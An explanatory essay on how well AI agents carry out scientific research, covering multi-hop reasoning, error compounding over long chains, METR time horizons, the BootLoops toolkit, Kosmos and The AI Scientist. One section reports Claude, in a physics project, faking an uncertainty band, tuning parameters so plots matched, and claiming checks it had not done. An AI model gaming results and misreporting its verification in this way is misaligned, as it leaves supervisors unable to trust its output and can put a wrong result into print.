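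Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Greenblatt had models answer, without writing any reasoning, questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. This question has two hops, because the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

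These are well-known facts that appear in thousands of documents, so the results don't show that a model could silently combine two obscure findings it had read once each. Someone looking for such a connection should put both papers in the context window and let the model write out its reasoning, but they would still have to work out which two papers to choose.

### Removing dangerous documents from training data

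Some developers try to make models safer by removing documents on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, from the training text. With the same experiments, Treutlein and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from hints in other documents. Their results suggest that it sometimes could, if many documents contained hints about the same fact. A long laboratory procedure should be harder to reconstruct than the name of a city, because each of its many details would need its own set of hints.

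In the two-hop experiments, models often failed to combine facts from separate documents, but only when they had to answer at once. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, which lets them combine the facts, so scattering dangerous information across documents offers little protection. Scattering may offer some chance of detection, because a model that has to write down an intermediate step leaves text that developers can monitor. Greenblatt's results suggest that developers shouldn't count on this for short chains of familiar facts.

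Removing documents can still help. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, without an obvious loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

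An agent with web access could therefore look up some of what its developers had removed. Developers who rely on filtering would also need to control what the agent can search for and read. The study used small models, so it doesn't show how much a much larger model could infer from what remained.

### BootLoops

Connections between mathematical methods are much easier to check than those between a food and a disease. In *BootLoops*, Matthew Schwartz (2026), a particle physicist at Harvard, describes a toolkit released that October that uses a language model to apply exact methods from one science to problems in another. Agents in NatureBench did somewhat worse on tasks that mixed fields, but they had to devise their own methods within four hours, whereas BootLoops supplies working programs from several fields.

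An agent running on Claude operated the toolkit and wrote most of it, while Schwartz chose the targets and set the standards. The physics calculations alone required about 100 new programs. Some implement methods that researchers had described in papers but never released as code. Each program comes with instructions on when to use it and how to test its answer, so that another model can take over. One of the toolkit's working protocols is to try a method on a problem with a planted answer before using it on real data.

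The main example links particle physics to statistics. Physicists use Feynman integrals to predict what happens when particles collide. Statisticians compare hypotheses using the evidence, which is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over all the values that the hypothesis leaves open. Both can be written as an integral of polynomials raised to powers. The powers come from the lines in a diagram of the collision in physics, and from the number of times each outcome occurred in statistics.

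Schwartz illustrates the statistical side with a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 flips. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it has an unknown bias x, and every value of x is equally likely beforehand, the evidence for k heads in n flips is:

Z = ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For 8 heads in 10 flips this is 1/495. The data are therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as if it is fair, which is weak evidence of bias.

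You can also get the answer without the integral by starting at 1 and multiplying by (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2) for each head, and by (tails so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2) for each tail. Eight heads give 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 8/9 = 1/9. Two tails then multiply this by 1/10 and 2/11, which gives 1/495 again.

Particle physicists have developed powerful versions of this shortcut. Their programs find relations between thousands or even millions of integrals and reduce them to a small set that they can solve. BootLoops uses the same programs on statistical problems with many more unknowns than a coin.

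One such problem is using DNA to work out how four species, such as humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, are related. There are three possible family trees if we ignore where the common ancestor sits. Biologists line up the four DNA sequences and count how often each pattern occurs, such as positions where humans and chimpanzees share one letter and gorillas and orangutans share another. These counts correspond to the numbers of heads and tails, and the tree's five branch lengths correspond to the coin's unknown bias.

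For 30 years biologists have estimated the evidence for each evolutionary tree by random sampling, and the error bars are estimates too. BootLoops can calculate this evidence as an exact fraction. Annihilator, a program Claude wrote for Feynman integrals, finds the relations needed for the trees without being modified. An exact answer can show that two trees are perfectly tied, which sampling can't establish.

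So far the exact method handles only four or five species under simple models of how DNA changes, and the computation required rises steeply with more species. Biologists often need to compare dozens or hundreds. The connection was also not entirely new, because mathematicians working on statistics had already calculated integrals of this type for small models. Schwartz acknowledges that none of the individual methods is new. The toolkit's contribution is putting them into programs that work together and that people can use without mastering several fields.

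### Why programs compute every number

In BootLoops, Claude plans each calculation, chooses the programs and writes new ones where necessary. The programs produce every number and symbol in the results. A language model that wrote the digits itself could easily produce a wrong number that looked right.

Ordinary programs can also fail without warning. Schwartz demonstrates this with a standard example called Muller's recurrence. It starts with the numbers 2 and −4 and calculates each new number from the previous two:

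xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁)

The true value of x₁₀₀ is about 6.00000002, but a program using ordinary arithmetic gives 100. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, and in this sequence a rounding error grows about 17-fold at every step. The program gives 100 even with 50 digits of precision.

BootLoops uses ball arithmetic, in which each number comes with a radius guaranteed to cover the true value. If the radius gets too large, the program repeats the calculation with more digits. For Muller's recurrence, it increases the precision from 30 digits to 240 before it can certify the answer. If it can't guarantee the digits requested, it returns no number and reports which check failed.

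The physics results have to pass a stricter check. When the toolkit finds a formula for a Feynman integral, a separate calculation computes the integral's value at points not used to find the formula, and the formula must agree with it to at least 30 digits. Thirty formulas have met this standard. Fifteen of them were for integrals that other physicists had already solved, and all fifteen matched the published formulas. Schwartz could find no earlier solution for the other fifteen. Agreement to 30 digits makes a coincidence extremely unlikely, though it is not a mathematical proof.

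Some questions require a program to search every possible case. A bug might cause it to skip some and still report that the search was complete. BootLoops guards against this by planting cases with known answers and checking that the program finds them.

These checks provide the strict filter that Swanson's scheme lacks. If Claude wrongly decides that two integrals have the same form, a program can usually catch the mistake quickly, without recruiting patients or waiting 12 weeks.

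The checks cover only the calculation. Someone still has to judge whether it answers the right question, even though the paper states that "no result rests on the model's judgment". The simplest model of DNA treats every substitution of one letter for another as equally likely and assumes that each position evolves independently. If those assumptions are badly wrong for a group of species, the result will be an exact answer about an unrealistic model. A language model can also borrow the wrong mathematics, as Claude did when it copied an unsuitable formula in an earlier physics project.

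### Correct but unremarkable connections

The project produced 36 preprints in three months. Their subjects range from string theory and single-cell biology to Medicare's quality ratings and the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered medieval book. Few human researchers could contribute to so many fields in a career.

*Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz's 2026 account of the project on Anthropic's website, describes the early connections as "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable". Schwartz then worked with specialists to direct the toolkit towards questions that mattered in their fields. Specialists co-authored several of the preprints.

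If random sampling already shows that one family tree is a million times more probable than its rivals, calculating the exact figure won't change a biologist's conclusion. An exact answer matters more when a decision depends on a small difference. US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, and the official calculation drops any fraction of a part per billion. A site with an average of 70.9 therefore counts as 70 and meets the standard, but it would fail if the average were rounded to the nearest whole number. BootLoops can repeat the whole official calculation exactly to show how much the rounding rules affect which sites pass.

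An answer can also be important because specialists have been looking for it. In 1939 the mathematician George Watson found a formula for an integral that describes a random walk through a cubic grid. Mathematicians didn't know whether a similar formula existed when the walker moves at a different rate along each axis. They hoped for a product of two functions called elliptic integrals, and any such product satisfies a differential equation of order 4. BootLoops proved that the general integral satisfies no equation of order lower than 5, so the formula they hoped for does not exist. It also ruled out related formulas.

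Schwartz argues that most combinations of a method from one field and a question from another remain unexplored because hardly anyone knows both. This is probably true, and Swanson made a similar argument forty years earlier. But some combinations are unexplored because they aren't worth exploring, and Claude needed specialists to identify them. Specialists can do this for a few dozen projects, but not for half a million leads.

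### Recording a borrowed idea

Specialists could more easily judge an idea borrowed from another field if its proposer stated what it depends on. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for this called a Transfer Object. It lists the assumptions behind the idea, the mismatches between the two fields and a test that could lead researchers to reject the idea. Experts from both fields then decide whether to proceed.

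The entries below are invented, but they show what such a record might contain for fish oil and for the family trees.

| | Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome | Physics methods for family trees |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Thick blood and clumping platelets help to cause attacks | A simple model describes how the DNA changed |
| Mismatches | Many fish oil studies involved people without Raynaud's | Biologists often compare far more than five species |
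| Rejection test | In a blind trial, patients on fish oil have attacks in cold water as often as patients on olive oil | On real DNA, exact results never change which tree biologists prefer |

The rejection test for the family trees would identify a connection that is correct but makes no difference. The fish oil test would give a mixed result, because patients with primary Raynaud's improved and those with secondary Raynaud's did not. If the assumptions were written down, researchers could ask whether thick blood plays a different role in the two forms.

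Transfer Objects are part of BLAZE, a proposed system that keeps hypotheses, experiments, objections and failures in one linked record. Yao and colleagues have not shown that BLAZE leads to reliable transfer between fields. Their completed case studies examine, among other things, whether the system keeps negative results and whether others can trace how it reached a conclusion.

Filling in the records would also take work, though a language model could draft them. A model that has just proposed an analogy may not be good at spotting where it fails, so a second model or a specialist should list the mismatches. The rejection test should be written before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it would be too easy to decide that the idea never applied to the patients who didn't improve.

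## Keeping a long chain of reasoning correct

Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome in only two steps. An agent that reads several papers, reruns their code and compares the results with a protocol may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any one could make the conclusion wrong.

### A simple model of errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, the agent completes a 10-step chain correctly 90% of the time, but a 200-step chain only 13% of the time.

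To find the length at which success and failure are equally likely, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length the agent can manage four times out of five.

| Chance that each step is right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
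| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but it makes the chain a model can finish ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

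Checking each step has the same effect as using a more accurate agent. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its error rate is e = 1 − p, and a check that repairs a share c of the errors lowers that rate to e(1 − c). For an agent with a 1% error rate, a check that repairs 90% of errors leaves a rate of 0.1%. This raises the number of steps the agent can take with an even chance of making no uncorrected errors from 69 to 693.

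A careless check can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the same check also wrongly changes 1% of the steps that were already right. That adds 0.99% to the 0.1% of errors it missed, for a total of 1.09%, slightly more than the 1% error rate without the check.

### Where the model fails

Real steps differ in difficulty. If an agent gets each of 99 steps right 99.99% of the time and one more step right half the time, it gets the whole chain right 49.5% of the time. Putting the average accuracy of 99.49% into the formula would predict 60%. Making the easy steps even more reliable would barely help. In the invented cell experiment, recomputing an average is an easy step and realising that the control wells need the same treatment is the hard one, so an hour of checking is better spent on the control wells.

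Errors also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds.

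Clustering makes the formula underestimate the average success rate. If an agent never errs on half of its projects and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average accuracy per step is 99%. It will finish 51% of 200-step projects correctly, not the 13% that the formula gives. But clustering makes rerunning the agent less useful, because it will probably fail the same projects again.

Finally, many errors do no harm, though the formula treats them as fatal. An agent that opens the wrong file usually notices and opens another, and a fruitless search only wastes time.

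### METR's time horizons

It is hard to say how many steps a real task contains, so METR measures its length by how long a human expert takes. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR pays experts to attempt the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve, which can be written as:

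P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 1/2. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon the more useful figure for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

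On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours that November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

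In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

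A one-week horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. It doesn't mean that an agent works alone for a week, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work, so it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that standard, extracting one number from each of 1,000 papers is a short task, while working out why two of the papers disagree could be a long one.

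The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so the "working week" is less well established than the speed of progress.

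Horizons on everyday research work may be far shorter than METR's estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. Faisal gives Naam's figures for the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert the METR-scale estimates from another index of model capability. The shorter horizons are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

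The new judgement tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. There were only a few such tasks, but deciding what a set of papers implies is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

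In the simple model, the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that could be hard only because of its length. They gave each language model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

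Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from 2025 without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If accuracy were the same on every turn, that would correspond to about 95% per turn. Since the larger models started out almost perfect, their accuracy must have fallen in later turns. The researchers confirmed this by scoring each turn separately.

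The drop in accuracy had two possible causes. The text in the context window was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own wrong totals. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history before turn 100, making all the earlier answers right in some tests and a chosen share of them wrong in others. Even with a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total.

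Making models bigger helped them stay accurate over more turns but did not reduce self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are many times larger than Qwen3-32B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a history free of errors, but became less accurate when the history contained errors.

Letting the models reason before answering did solve it, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. In their written reasoning, they didn't refer back to their earlier totals. Reasoning also let models do many additions in a single turn. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. In the simple model, GPT-5's result implies about one fatal error in 9,750 steps.

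These models are more than a year old, and today's leading models routinely reason before answering, so self-conditioning in this form may matter much less. But a model can avoid relying on its old totals only when it can recompute the answer from scratch. An agent that spent three hours rerunning an analysis will normally reuse the result. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed runs on more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They based that estimate on descriptions of what went wrong, which are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

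### Notes, summaries and fresh sessions

One remedy is to remove old material from the context window. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, the models stayed accurate for longer. This worked because the task was to keep a running total, and the latest total contains everything needed for the next one. In research, the latest result rarely contains everything needed for the next step. If the harness discards the turn in which an agent read the plate map, the agent can't recover the map from its latest result.

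Asking models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Summaries keep some of the old material, but each round of summarising loses more. If each summary replaces the one before and has a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the chance that the detail survives ten rounds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A note that names the original file avoids this loss, because the agent can reread the file.

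Starting a new session clears clutter and old mistakes from the context window, but any errors in the notes the agent loads remain. The new session also lacks the surrounding text that might have led the agent to doubt those notes. For the cell experiment, "Script drops four treated edge wells; controls not yet checked" would be a much safer note than "exclusions justified" because it leaves open whether the exclusions are justified.

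### A physics paper in two weeks

Schwartz tried notes of this kind on a real calculation before building BootLoops. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a particle physics problem, and published an account of the work in March 2026. When electrons collide with positrons, their antimatter counterparts, other particles spray out. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter and predict how often each value should occur. The usual approximations break down at a kink in that distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there.

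Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, with established methods and steps that an expert could check. Claude had to do all the work. Schwartz could give it only written instructions and calculations by GPT and Gemini, and could not edit its files.

When Schwartz asked for the whole paper in one prompt, every leading model failed. Schwartz then asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 to propose plans and had them merge the best parts into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the tasks one by one, writing each result in a separate file and a summary for each stage. It read its previous summary before starting a new task. Schwartz found that Claude did better with information it could look up than with information it had to hold in context.

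The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, but Claude still needed supervision. It reported that it was ready for the second stage after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and it later crashed and lost its context. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. Its equations looked right, and its plots agreed with simulations.

Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the underlying errors. One plot was supposed to show the combined uncertainty from three sources. Claude decided that one source made the band too wide, left it out, and then smoothed the curve. The finished plot looked as a physicist would hope. This was worse than leaving the plots wrong, because a visible mismatch might have led Schwartz to the mistake.

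The most serious mistake was near the beginning, in the factorisation formula that the whole paper depended on. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the problem at first. Confirming the error took hours. Once Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive the formula again from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the quantities that depended on it.

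Claude checked its own work poorly. It reported that it had verified results when it had not, and some of its verification documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. In one program it simplified a formula so much that the physics was lost and the result passed a standard test automatically. When Schwartz asked it to look for mistakes, it tended to stop after finding one. He had to repeat the request until it found nothing new, and even that didn't reveal the faked uncertainty band.

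Other checks worked better. Comparing the draft with the task files often turned up formulas that didn't match, which is a good reason to keep the files. Physicists also have standard tests for such calculations, such as whether a new formula gives the known answer in a simpler case. Each of these tests revealed bugs. Claude could run each one in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run. GPT and Gemini also caught some of Claude's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Agreement among the three models suggested that a result was right but didn't guarantee it, because in a few places they all missed the same terms.

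Getting the results right took about a week. The whole project used 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of computing, and produced over 110 drafts. The paper came out on 5 January 2026, and Schwartz considers its corrected factorisation formula a real contribution to the field. Schwartz estimates that doing the same work alone would have taken three to five months, and doing it with a student would have taken one to two years.

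This was one project with a model that is now a year old, and the estimate of time saved is Schwartz's own. The failure still matters, because a supervisor without Schwartz's expertise could have had a professional-looking paper after three days, with matching plots and a wrong central formula.

### Calculations with a definite answer

Current models do much better when someone else has posed the problem and its answer is a number. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gathered 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less without AI. Many of the specialists changed the conditions of a calculation from a recent paper, so that a solver would have to find, reconstruct and adapt the method. Graders compared only the final answers, which are too specific to guess.

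Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without it.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct answers cost less than $3 each on average. If a typical problem took 100 steps, a success rate of 98% would mean about one fatal error in every 5,000 steps. Web search made little difference, although many problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature.

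The weaker models made some of the same mistakes as Claude Opus 4.5. One problem is set in a four-dimensional model of spacetime, while the closest published paper works in five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem. GLM 5.3 also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it from one to the next. This error accounts for most of the difference between its two scores.

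Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first. When the specialists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected versions matched the model's answers. Strong models are now accurate enough that a disagreement with the reference answer can reveal an expert's mistake.

Checkable answers probably don't explain the whole contrast with Schwartz's project. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after that project and might have avoided the bad formula there too. The tasks also differ. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a definite calculation only late in a project, after choosing a question and making it calculable. In their experience, agents are still poor at recognising that a problem is too hard and switching to an easier, related one that is just as interesting.

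A correct number also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point about analytical arguments, where the derivation matters as much as the result. It has 63 problems that ask the model to derive a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. The failures it records include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

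### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof if it is written in enough detail in a language such as Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but not in a form that a computer could check. Claude took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

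Without a checker, an ordinary agent would have almost no chance of getting a chain that long right. If each intermediate theorem counts as one step, Claude would need an error rate below about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance of proving them all correctly. Lean removes that requirement because it rejects any proof with a gap, and the agent can try again. In the simple model, c is therefore 1 and the remaining error rate e(1 − c) is 0. If Claude got a proof right only half the time, it would need two attempts on average. Its mistakes would slow it down, but they wouldn't reach the final result.

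Schwartz's project had nothing equivalent to stop Claude from going on to the next task with a wrong formula. By the time anyone noticed, dozens of later results depended on that formula.

Lean checks that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. That check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement fits on one line. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that Claude's proof holds "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

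Deciding what a result implies can be harder than checking that it is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. An attack can be mathematically correct without endangering anything people rely on, and a proof checker can't determine whether it does. Anthropic's researchers judged that neither attack currently affects systems in use.

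## Systems that carry out a whole research project

When Claude worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, it had a fixed goal and a checker that rejected every mistake. In most research, somebody has to decide what to try next as results come in, and the work soon no longer fits in a single context window. Several systems therefore divide a project among dozens or hundreds of agent runs, with a harness that stores the findings and selects tasks for later runs.

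These systems follow three main designs. Kosmos keeps a shared record that many agents read and update. The AI Scientist builds a tree of experiments and continues from the best branch. The Agentic Scientist uses a controller that assigns work and checks it against rubrics.

### A shared record: Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, from the company Edison Scientific, that looks for discoveries in existing data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos then works in cycles. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents write and run analysis code, while others search for and read papers. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which the researchers call a structured world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which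 every statement cites either a paper or the notebook that contains the relevant code.

In one run, Kosmos's objective was to explain why certain neurons in mice are especially vulnerable to ageing. An analysis agent found that a gene called Atp10a was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones. A literature agent found that the gene makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Further analysis showed that Atp10a and nine other flippase genes became less active with age. Kosmos proposed that old neurons expose a fat that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the neurons.

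The researchers saw a weaker version of the same pattern in another group's mouse data. But all this evidence is about gene activity, so someone would still have to check whether immune cells remove these neurons.

An average run read 1,500 papers in 36 literature tasks and wrote 42,000 lines of code in 166 analysis tasks. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, a person would need 707 hours to do the same work, or about 4.1 months full-time. Seven academic groups that worked with the developers estimated 6.1 months on average. The lower figure assumes a person would need to read all 1,500 papers, and the higher one relies on the groups' guesses about work they hadn't done.

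### How accurate Kosmos's reports are

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to check each one by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages and the total of 102.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
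|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Overall accuracy looks fairly good mainly because only 19 of the statements were synthesis, where accuracy was weaker. That sample is also too small to measure synthesis accuracy precisely, since the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 77%. A typical discovery report contains about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy rate about five would be wrong.

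Kosmos made mistakes of this kind even in the runs that its developers present as successes. In a study of scarring in the heart, it proposed that a genetic variant stops a regulatory molecule from attaching to a gene, but the databases list no predicted attachment site there. In a study of cooled mouse brains, it ruled out that the brains were making new building blocks for DNA and RNA, although the data came from a single point in time and so couldn't show how fast anything was being made. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often mistakes statistical significance for scientific importance.

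*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) is an independent audit of three more Kosmos hypotheses, all about how cells or patients respond to radiation. It compared the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random picks from the same data.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation. The relationship was slightly negative, and 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. The dataset covered only four cell types, so rankings by gene activity and by radiation response would match perfectly or be exactly reversed 8% of the time by chance. Even a perfect match could therefore hardly have supported the hypothesis.

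Another hypothesis, that a 12-gene score could predict whether prostate cancer would return, had mixed results. The score ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores did, but the difference in risk it found was unremarkable.

The remaining hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. OGT did no better than a typical random gene, but only 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but that may be too generous. At a rate of 0.39%, about 78 genes in a dataset of 20,000 would do as well, so if Kosmos searched the same data for strong predictors, it was bound to find a gene like CDO1. A test on new cells would be more convincing.

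Nobody seems to have published a larger outside audit, and Kosmos is now a year old.

### A search tree: The AI Scientist

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that does machine learning research. People choose a subfield, and the system proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, and tests the rest.

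In its more open-ended version, the system organizes its experiments as a tree. Each node contains a version of the code and its results, and the system creates new nodes by modifying that code. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Each stage after the first starts from the best node of the previous stage. The system then writes the paper and reviews it.

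A tree lets an agent abandon a bad idea without losing the good ones. However, the node with the highest score can owe part of that score to luck. Suppose ten versions of a program are equally accurate, but random variation in each measured score has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An agent that reports this score without a fresh test will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

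An agent also needs more than a written summary to return to an old branch. Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026) saves the whole workspace at each checkpoint, including code, data and trained models. When an agent reaches a dead end or fills its context window, it can restore an earlier workspace and continue from there. The system earned a medal on 70.2% of tasks in MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, 4.9 percentage points above the best earlier result. This score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from saving workspaces.

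Yamada and colleagues submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received an average score of 6.33, high enough to pass. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any paper that passed.

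The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the main conference 32%. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, about two would pass on average, and at least one would pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), so one pass out of three is no better than ordinary submissions would do. People had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The researchers' own reviewers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Common problems included undeveloped ideas, code that didn't do what the paper described, and inaccurate citations.

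The result was new in 2025, as no paper written entirely by AI had passed this kind of review before. But the models behind it are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do.

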